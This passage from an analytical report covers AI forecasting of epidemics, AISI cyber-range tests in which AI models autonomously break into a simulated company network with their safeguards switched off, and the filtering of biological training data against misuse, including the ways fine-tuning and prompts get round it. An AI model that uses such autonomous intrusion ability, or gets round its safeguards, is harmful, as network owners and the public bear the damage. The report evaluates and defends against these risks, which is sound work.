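| Claude, prompted only | 62% | 48% | 56% | 5 |
| EpiEvolve | 75% | 56% | 63% | 2 |

Claude did as well on average as the fine-tuned model, so the task no longer required training a specialized model. A written record of past mistakes helped, but updating the weights each week hardly did. Both results are uncertain because LLaMA2 and Claude came out after most or all of these events, and their pretraining data may have included accounts of them. Lu and colleagues also report 33% for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That comparison is hard to trust because the CDC forecast's 14% for BA.5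 is below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that converting its numerical forecasts into five categories lost some information.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

A language model can also write the forecasting program instead of making the forecast. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA that works by trial and error:

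1. A language model writes a program for the task, often starting from a summary of a published method.
2. The system runs the program on past data and scores its forecasts.
3. A search procedure picks an earlier program to improve, favouring those that scored well or that it has seldom tried to improve.
4. The model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

The system therefore gets its information from published research, past case counts and the feedback from each score.

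It was compared with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combines weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from dozens of expert teams into an ensemble. Ensembles are a strong baseline. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model consistently performed best, but that ensembles did better overall.

The hub's weighted interval score averages the errors of several forecast ranges, and lower is better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is

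width of the range + 10 · distance by which the outcome missed it

If a team forecasts 100 to 200 admissions and 230 occur, the penalty is 100 + 10 · 30 = 400. With a range of 50 to 300, the penalty would have been only 250. A narrower range lowers the penalty only if the outcome falls inside it or close to it.

For the 2024/25 season, ERA chose a new program for each forecasting period by testing candidates on the previous six weeks. Its forecasts averaged 26, against 29 for the ensemble. In a separate three-week test, 14 of its strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those were hybrids of two existing methods. The training data went back to August 2020, so the record wasn't short.

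Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this retrospective test had been unfair. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, and ERA had used the corrected figures, while the expert teams had worked with the ones available each week. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the most recent figure was later revised.

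| Later change in the latest figure | ERA's error as a share of the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 100% |
| 1% to 5% | 92% |
| 5% to 10% | 95% |
| 10% to 25% | 90% |
| More than 25% | 69% |

Where the figures were hardly corrected, the two performed equally well, so Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of the advantage to the corrections. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the advantage. The corrected figures leaked later information into the test, as web pages do in political backtests when they carry an old date but contain newer text. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the ensemble was still an impressive result.

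Google then entered a revised system in the live competition. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that during the 2025/26 season the system consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another common respiratory virus. According to Bracher and Funk, it ranked first for all three diseases. For flu, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covered 39 models and ranked the agency's own ensemble seventh. Google's model came first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. Every team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so later corrections can't have helped here.

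### From familiar diseases to unknown ones

Flu and COVID-19 had years of records by 2025. RSV had fewer, and Martinson and colleagues describe it as a "cold start" that their system handled successfully. That is good evidence that AI can forecast from a short data series. But RSV comes back every winter and doctors have studied it for decades, so the system lacked task examples, not basic knowledge of the disease.

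Turning points are hard to forecast even for familiar diseases. The CDC ensemble's 95% ranges missed both the steep rise in flu admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many of the models in a live trial the winter before predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. For severe respiratory infections, they predicted a turn in late January, but it came in mid-February. A government facing a new disease most wants to know when cases will peak, and forecasters won't have data from earlier winters to guide them.

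Researchers could test forecasts on the first weeks of COVID-19, but any current language model's training data includes accounts of how the pandemic went. A model trained only on simulations avoids that problem, although its developers may have built the simulator with COVID-19 in mind. Simulated diseases with unusual properties would make a cleaner test, since *Reservoir* provides the true answers, but they can only behave in ways that someone thought to program. The most convincing test would be to publish forecasts during the first weeks of the next real outbreak and keep dated copies of the data behind them.

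Better data would help in the meantime, whichever model a government uses. In April 2020, Naudé called for extensive testing to find out who was infectious. In the example of the city with 60 cases, such testing could show whether the disease was spreading or laboratories were just finding more of it.

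## Attacking computer networks that no model has seen

Breaking into computer networks, like forecasting epidemics, is a task with little training data. Organisations set up their networks differently, and attackers and victims seldom publish a full record of an intrusion, so there are few complete examples to train a system on. But an attacker can try something and see the result within seconds, while a forecaster may wait a week for new counts. As late as 2025, British officials expected the need for good training data to limit the most advanced uses of AI to a few states. In December 2026, a British government institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed, although the network was new and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

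### A forecast that rested on training data

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would change cyber attacks over the next two years. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money would manage the more sophisticated uses of AI. A model might write malware (malicious software) that security filters would miss, "but only if it is trained on quality exploit data". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a system's flaw. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model.

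These phrases have fixed meanings for British intelligence analysts. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

The forecast assumed that hacking worked like supervised learning, so a system would have to learn from a large collection of exploits before it could produce them. The NCSC wrote that the barriers to automating reconnaissance, deception and malware on a larger scale were all mainly related to data. It expected those barriers to fall after 2025, because attackers could train models on the data they stole. It expected AI to help least with lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. States and organised criminals would gain very little there, and novices would gain nothing.

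The agency assumed no major breakthrough in AI, but warned that one could change the outlook for malware and for exploits of unknown flaws. It also saw a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, since public models already saved attackers much of the work of building their own. In June 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, judged that models could not find vulnerabilities unaided.

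In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still treated training data as a constraint. The agency expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with money, expertise and "quality training data" would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or adapt models that companies sold or released openly. The agency expected the most important change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws, and thought AI would improve known methods of attack rather than create new ones. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 because they would still need skilled people, though it also wrote that "technical surprise is likely".

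The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, extends the projections to 2028. In its annual review that month, the agency warned that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). (Ransomware attackers lock an organisation's data and demand payment.) The agency also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would be using AI routinely in cyber operations by then.

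Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because people could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on an enormous scale. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. His explanation of the danger did not mention scarce training data. The agency had been concerned in 2024 with who could train a capable system, whereas Horne was concerned with what people could do using systems that already existed.

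### Practice networks with a planted route

Researchers can't test a model's attacks on a real company's network, so they build imitation networks called cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, began with public hacking puzzles called Capture the Flag challenges. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders do. People also post solutions to public puzzles online, so a custom range lowers the risk that a model has already seen the answers in training (contamination).

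AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of steps. The model has to plan an attack, carry out the steps in order and recover when something fails. The designers made sure that the earlier ranges had a workable attack route. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

The best known of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Later that year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

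Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and has only one try will complete all 32 steps in about 3% of its runs (0.9³²). If it notices its failures and can try again, its chances are much better.

| Tries at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |

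The table assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. But a model that has misunderstood the network will fail again for the same reason unless it comes up with a new idea about what is wrong. A moderate improvement in noticing and correcting mistakes could therefore take a model from almost never finishing a range to almost always finishing it. So a jump from no successes to a perfect record is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

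### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The designers listed the likely threats and followed many standard defensive practices. They did not plant an attack path. The aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit one by themselves, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

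The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people had spent five months building the network, so when some news reports contrasted those five months with the five-hour run, they weren't comparing AI attackers with human ones.

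Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have a run of twelve only about one time in twenty. The results are much weaker evidence about networks in general, because AISI ran all twelve on the same one. If Zero Energy happens to contain a weakness that suits the Astra models, they could exploit it every time and still fail on another company's network. A few runs on each of ten different ranges would be much better evidence about networks in general than a hundred more runs on the same range.

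Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. The results therefore show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards or stole the weights, rather than what a member of the public could do with it.

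Defenders would make failed attempts riskier, because a security team might notice a failure and end the attack. Suppose a model passes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and can retry until it is caught. It would complete all 32 steps in about 84% of runs if each failure had a 5% chance of ending the attack, but in only about 18% if that chance were 50%. So an attentive security team could stop most attacks by a model that beats the undefended range nearly every time. AISI didn't measure whether the Astra models could avoid detection, stay in the network or do real damage.

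The setup error left the models without login details, but it put them in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. A test by the consultancy Booz Allen suggests that the starting point can matter a lot. Given one employee's stolen login, Claude Mythos took administrator control every time, as The Next Web reports in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When the models started outside with no login, only Claude Mythos got in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

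The lack of internet access put the models at a disadvantage. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer possible ways in. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or a different prompt.

Even with the foothold, the result fits badly with the 2024 forecast. An attacker who starts inside a network still has to move through it to reach the target, and the NCSC had expected AI to help least with this stage, known as lateral movement. The forecast covered only the two years to January 2026, though, and Claude Mythos Preview didn't complete The Last Ones until three months later.

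### Knowledge, experiments and the missing map

The models' lack of a map of the network did little to protect Zero Energy. No one had attacked it before, so the models could not have learned its weaknesses in training, and they could not look anything up because the internet was switched off. They had to learn about the network from their starting position and from what they found out by acting. For everything else, such as how software works and what mistakes administrators tend to make, they had to rely on their weights.

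According to AISI, both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra had approached the ARC-AGI-3 games in much the same way.

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed by someone with no examples. A combination lock with ten dials, each with ten positions, has ten billion combinations. A person may have to try them all if the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, but a hundred tries are enough if each dial clicks at its correct position. Real networks fall between these two cases, because some failed attempts reveal nothing and others help the attacker choose what to try next. A model with 15 hours to experiment can gather many of these clues.

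But feedback can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol could also act on the same network and see the results, yet it never succeeded. It had come close to completing The Last Ones, so it could carry out a long attack when a route existed. The Astra models either learned more from the same opportunities or made better use of what they learned. Most of that difference presumably came from their training, unless Sol only needed a larger budget.

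Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which part of the training made the difference. There are at least three possible explanations. The Astra models may be better at solving problems in general, which would fit their results on unfamiliar games. They may have learned more about security from manuals, program code and published reports of flaws. Or they may have practised on many artificial networks in post-training, as developers can do with ARC puzzles, in which case Zero Energy would be a new example of a familiar task. All three could be true, and AISI's results can't distinguish between them.

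Two experiments would help narrow down the explanation. In the first, a tester could write up what GPT-6 Astra discovered about the network, without its plan of attack, and put the notes in Sol's prompt. If Sol then succeeded, its main difficulty had been finding this information, and if it still failed, the difficulty was using it. In the second, much more expensive experiment, a developer would train two versions of the same model, one of them without any security material, and run both on the range. If the version without it did nearly as well, general problem-solving would be the better explanation.

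The result is also consistent with the NCSC's view that training data is crucial, since the Astra models may well have learned from a lot of excellent security data. But in 2024, the agency expected attackers to need their own collections of exploits or help from someone who had one. An AI company can now train a model once and every customer benefits, including any who get past the safeguards. The agency partly anticipated this when it noted that public models spared attackers from building their own.

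### Finding flaws unaided

Zero Energy only partly contradicts the Turing Institute's view. A model can break into a network by combining known weaknesses and configuration mistakes, without finding a flaw that a product's makers didn't know about.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to a direct test. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared attack route. Some challenges require a model to discover a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one.

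| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for models. The scores also don't show how many successes involved a new flaw. Even so, the Turing Institute's view no longer describes the best models. The forecast that AI would make its biggest difference in finding and exploiting flaws looks more accurate. METR's evidence of faster vulnerability discovery and the repairs Horne listed also support that forecast.

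The elite challenges show there is still a limit. Both models failed all of them, even though GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that beat Zero Energy every time. An attacker needs only one workable path through a network's many parts, but a challenge built around a single well-made product may offer no easier alternative.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attackers have used AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses. On 24 November 2026, a week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had fallen victim to attackers using software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Developers had made such software for security staff to test their own defences. But the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing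 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get.

The annual review describes a similar pattern in the year to the end of August 2026, before that rise began. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks relied on stolen logins, deception or known flaws in internet-connected systems. At large organisations, 88% of incidents started in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

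This is consistent with Zero Energy, where models found a route that nobody had planned, because the attackers and AISI were using AI under very different conditions. An attacker can choose among thousands of organisations and pick one that hasn't installed last year's security updates, so there is little reason to spend 15 hours on a hardened network. AISI had only one target, which its builders had tried to make secure. If known weaknesses still work, an attacker's use of them is little evidence of whether the attacker's model could have found a new one.

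The attackers also mostly used weaker models. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to commercial models that criminals resell illegally. The Decoder reports that a test using 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. A cheap run may fail, but an attacker with many possible victims can afford many failures.

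The NCSC's finding may also understate the use of new flaws, because investigators recognise known weaknesses more easily and victims may never notice the most skilful intrusions. The agency's reports contain no sign of many hidden attacks of this kind, though, and officials said on 3 November that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. The increase reported three weeks later is consistent with that statement, since those attacks used weaknesses that had been known for some time.

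So far, the 2025 forecast that AI would improve existing methods instead of creating new ones has held up well outside the laboratory. The forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 now looks weaker. Zero Energy doesn't refute it, because the attack was simulated, started from a foothold and faced no defenders, and "unlikely" still leaves a chance of about 30%. But the agency made that forecast because it thought skilled people would have to stay involved, and no person helped the models at any point in AISI's test. AISI itself had expected the range to remain difficult for longer, and it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

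The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the same day, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security patches faster, as KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both measures also help against the familiar attacks the agency had described a week earlier.

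How long organisations have to do this depends partly on when attackers get models as capable as the Astra pair but without safeguards. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, around April 2027. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single range with a planted route. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its earlier measurements of the gap whether open models would repeat the big jumps of 2026.

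## Keeping dangerous biological data out of training

Some AI developers deliberately make hazardous biology data-poor by removing it from a model's training data before pretraining, because they worry that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. This policy is based on the assumption that a model can't do what it never had the data to learn. Experiments largely support this for knowledge stored in a model's weights, but not for knowledge that a user puts in the prompt.

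Developers add most other safeguards after the initial training, by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests or by running separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. These safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a user can leave out the checking programs or retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. If the model never learned the dangerous material, a user has less to uncover.

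According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers commonly limit what language models know or can do, and increasingly do the same for specialised biological models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that it gave AI companies datasets and lists of dangerous topics for their filters. But companies seldom publish what they removed or how they checked the result, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained their own models.

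### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model learned from a full set of 550 billion tokens of text, and the others from filtered versions of it.

The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list and immediately passed about 92% of the documents. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used the classifier for the final part of training, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of 9.4%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing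 power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, since a filter has to be very thorough to catch every document containing a hazardous fact. If 20 documents contain the same fact and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a 1% chance of missing each document, that falls to 18%. One surviving document may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, however.

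Thorough filtering also removes harmless text. If 1,000 documents in a million were hazardous, a filter that removed 8.4% of the million would discard at least 83 harmless documents for every hazardous one. Much of the discarded text would be ordinary biology and medicine.

Measuring what the models had failed to learn was harder than it sounds. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. A model's score therefore says little about its knowledge unless we know how it guesses:

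score = k + (1 − k) · g

Here k is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, and g is its success rate when it guesses. If a model scores 50%, k is a third if it guesses at random, but only about 7% if it guesses by choosing the longest option.

The researchers therefore used two cleaned-up versions of the test. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second had the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the options side by side. On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but still got some questions right, perhaps through shortcuts that the cleaning had missed. On the second, they did no better than chance.

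The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, so removing the text seems to have done little harm, at least on standard tests. But exam-style benchmarks could easily miss damage in a narrow field close to the filtered subject, such as vaccine research.

The filtered models also resisted later training on the removed subject, through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Some of them stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. Casper, quoted by the University of Oxford (2025), said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't fully support this claim,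 because it tested only a limited amount of further training.

Training the models on false information worked less well than only filtering out the hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite those documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because even false text about biology made them better at exploiting weaknesses in the test.

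Filtering seems to work better for keeping technical knowledge out of a model than for preventing offensive behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce offensive text without any specific knowledge.

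### Closed-book and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, the prompt also contained the abstract, which included the answer.

When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still answer questions about a passage, a skill they had learned from billions of words on other subjects. In the Bayesian account, answering from a provided text was a very familiar task, even though the text was unfamiliar.

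Solved examples helped the filtered models less than a text containing the answer did. With 16 solved questions on the subject in the prompt, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. A model can learn from examples what kind of answer to give, but not facts the examples leave out.

Circuit breaking is a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing whenever a hazardous subject comes up. It affects both the model's knowledge and its use of that knowledge.

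| Safeguard | Knowledge of the subject | Use of a text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Works |
| Filtering | Mostly absent | Works |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Mostly absent | Disrupted |

Filtering and circuit breaking together did best across the attacks in the study, but they did not withstand every attack.

The open-book test was easy because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in front of them. The results therefore show that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph, but not that it could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan. With Kalamang, models made good use of example sentences but little use of a grammar's explanations. Today's models are far better at working with long texts than a 6.9-billion-weight model from 2025 that had no training in following instructions, so the gap between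 having a text and using it has probably narrowed.

An attacker also has to find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can retrieve the hazardous information, so can a person, and the model then adds less. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but weaker when the hard part is understanding the material, because a person may be able to download a paper they can't follow.

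A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same result. It could train a model without the hazardous material, then let approved scientists connect the model to a database containing that material. The same model would then give informed answers to a vaccine researcher but not to an anonymous user.

### Models of genes and proteins

Specialised biological models learn from gene and protein sequences rather than ordinary text. They are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading language models, so people can easily copy and modify them. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the version of the protein model they released openly. Evo 2, which could learn simple rules from examples in its prompt, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

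*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 lost accuracy on benchmarks about viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly at predictions about viruses that infect people. The evidence that leaving out data caused these weaknesses is stronger for ESM3, because its performance on other proteins hardly changed. There is no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on the missing genomes, so it is unclear how much of its weakness came from their absence.

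In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere compared models trained with and without viral proteins. The models shared the same design and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out viral proteins made every size worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

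The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, so larger models did not close it by generalising from related proteins. The models were tested on predicting how mutations affect proteins and scored by the correlation between predicted and measured effects. From the smallest to the largest size, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

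The filtered models still improved, which suggests that some knowledge carried over from other proteins. A model with 3 billion weights is also small compared with leading language models. Maiwald and colleagues had the resources to train only one model for each combination of size and filter, so part of the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable", because further training can restore some of the filtered abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lasted much longer than other safeguards. The two results are compatible, since AISI was asking whether filtering lasts long enough to rely on alone. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers or governments may also have to control access to the models or the data.

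They did not test whether material in the prompt could make up for the missing data, as it did for O'Brien's language models, but they consider this plausible for protein models that look up related proteins while making a prediction. They also did not measure danger. Their tests show how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, and no accepted benchmark converts these scores into a risk of harm.

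### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer can also keep a biological model private, or publish a description of it without the weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January 2026 report from the biosecurity programme NTI|bio, recommends deciding who may use a tool based on the tool's risk, as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains. Withholding the weights would be less effective if an AI agent could build its own copy from the published description.

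AISI worked with SecureBio on *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) because keeping a tool closed may not prevent misuse if someone can reverse-engineer it from limited public information. The agents received either a paper or only its abstract, and had to write a program that did the same job as the original tool.

*ReproBAIT* (2026), the paper on this test, reports that the agents reproduced selected functions of the tools but not complete tools. They did not consistently match the performance of the most complex tools. More public information made only a small difference, which varied with the task.

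That last result should worry anyone who hopes to protect a tool by publishing less about it. If an abstract is nearly as useful as a paper, the agents must be getting most of what they need elsewhere, presumably from the general knowledge of biology and machine learning in their weights. They may also have remembered particular tools from training, and the researchers checked the records of 72 attempts for signs of this. An agent that remembers a well-known tool might do much worse with one its developers never described publicly.

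Since the agents struggled with complex tools, managed access still offers some protection for now. The researchers expect the agents to improve.

### Controls on new data

If models are easy to copy and agents can rebuild parts of them, the data may be the easiest thing left to control. A proposal based on this reasoning was published in 2026 in two versions, one of them in *Science*. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the proposal to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. The abstract of the *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), notes that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology.

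Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data about pathogens into five levels by how much it could help a model learn to predict or design dangerous properties.

| Level | Who could use the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone |
| 1 | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
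| 4 | Users who have passed advance screening, in a secure environment |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. The rules would apply only to newly created data, since governments can't recall what is already public. In a secure environment, scientists send their programs to the data and get back only results that pass a check. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records through OpenSAFELY, although nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models.

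Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and coding skill are becoming easier to get, while new biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. Controls on data could also make it safer to release models openly, because someone who downloaded a filtered model would have trouble finding the data to retrain it. The AISI study gives them some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the loss stayed largely within those groups, so the models depended on data about the particular group and could not easily do without it. A narrow filter that removed 0.11% of the training data also had nearly two-thirds of the effect of one that removed 4.8%. (Maiwald is also an author of the data proposal.)

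But the same result limits what the controls could achieve, because restricting new data about one group of viruses would do little to reduce what models can learn about another group from public data. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous as training data than its sequence, though they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, which are plentiful, the levels would need to be redefined.

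The case for open data is strong, and the people behind the proposal accept much of it. Open data speeds up research, makes collaboration easier and lets other scientists check results. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), US guidance for federally funded research recognises data as a public good and favours openness, with exceptions for privacy and other sensitive material.

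Scientists already have experience with restrictions on data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data to protect privacy. The committees can take months to decide, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Researchers have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of study. Secure computing is also expensive, which would hurt small laboratories most.

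Bloomfield and colleagues designed their rules with these complaints in mind. Congress would set up an independent board to write specific definitions, leaving local committees little room for interpretation. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body, and public money would help pay for the secure computers. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They would also have to cover other countries, since a dataset published abroad is available everywhere, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that an international agreement will be hard to reach.

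Delay would do the most harm in a new epidemic. A permit system could have worsened the shortage of shared records that held researchers back in the first year of COVID-19. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but in the first weeks, when data is scarcest, nobody may know whether an outbreak is significant. An exemption would have to take effect automatically at the first credible report, without waiting for a board to meet.

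## Threat models that rely on novelty for protection

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means and to what target. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone without technical skills who uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The AI itself can also be the source of harm.

People sometimes leave a threat out of a threat model because it has no precedent, reasoning that an AI system can't do what it has never seen done. Four assumptions of this kind are common. Each is that the AI lacks access to some source of information, and each fails if another source can replace it.

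| Assumption | What the AI supposedly lacks | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
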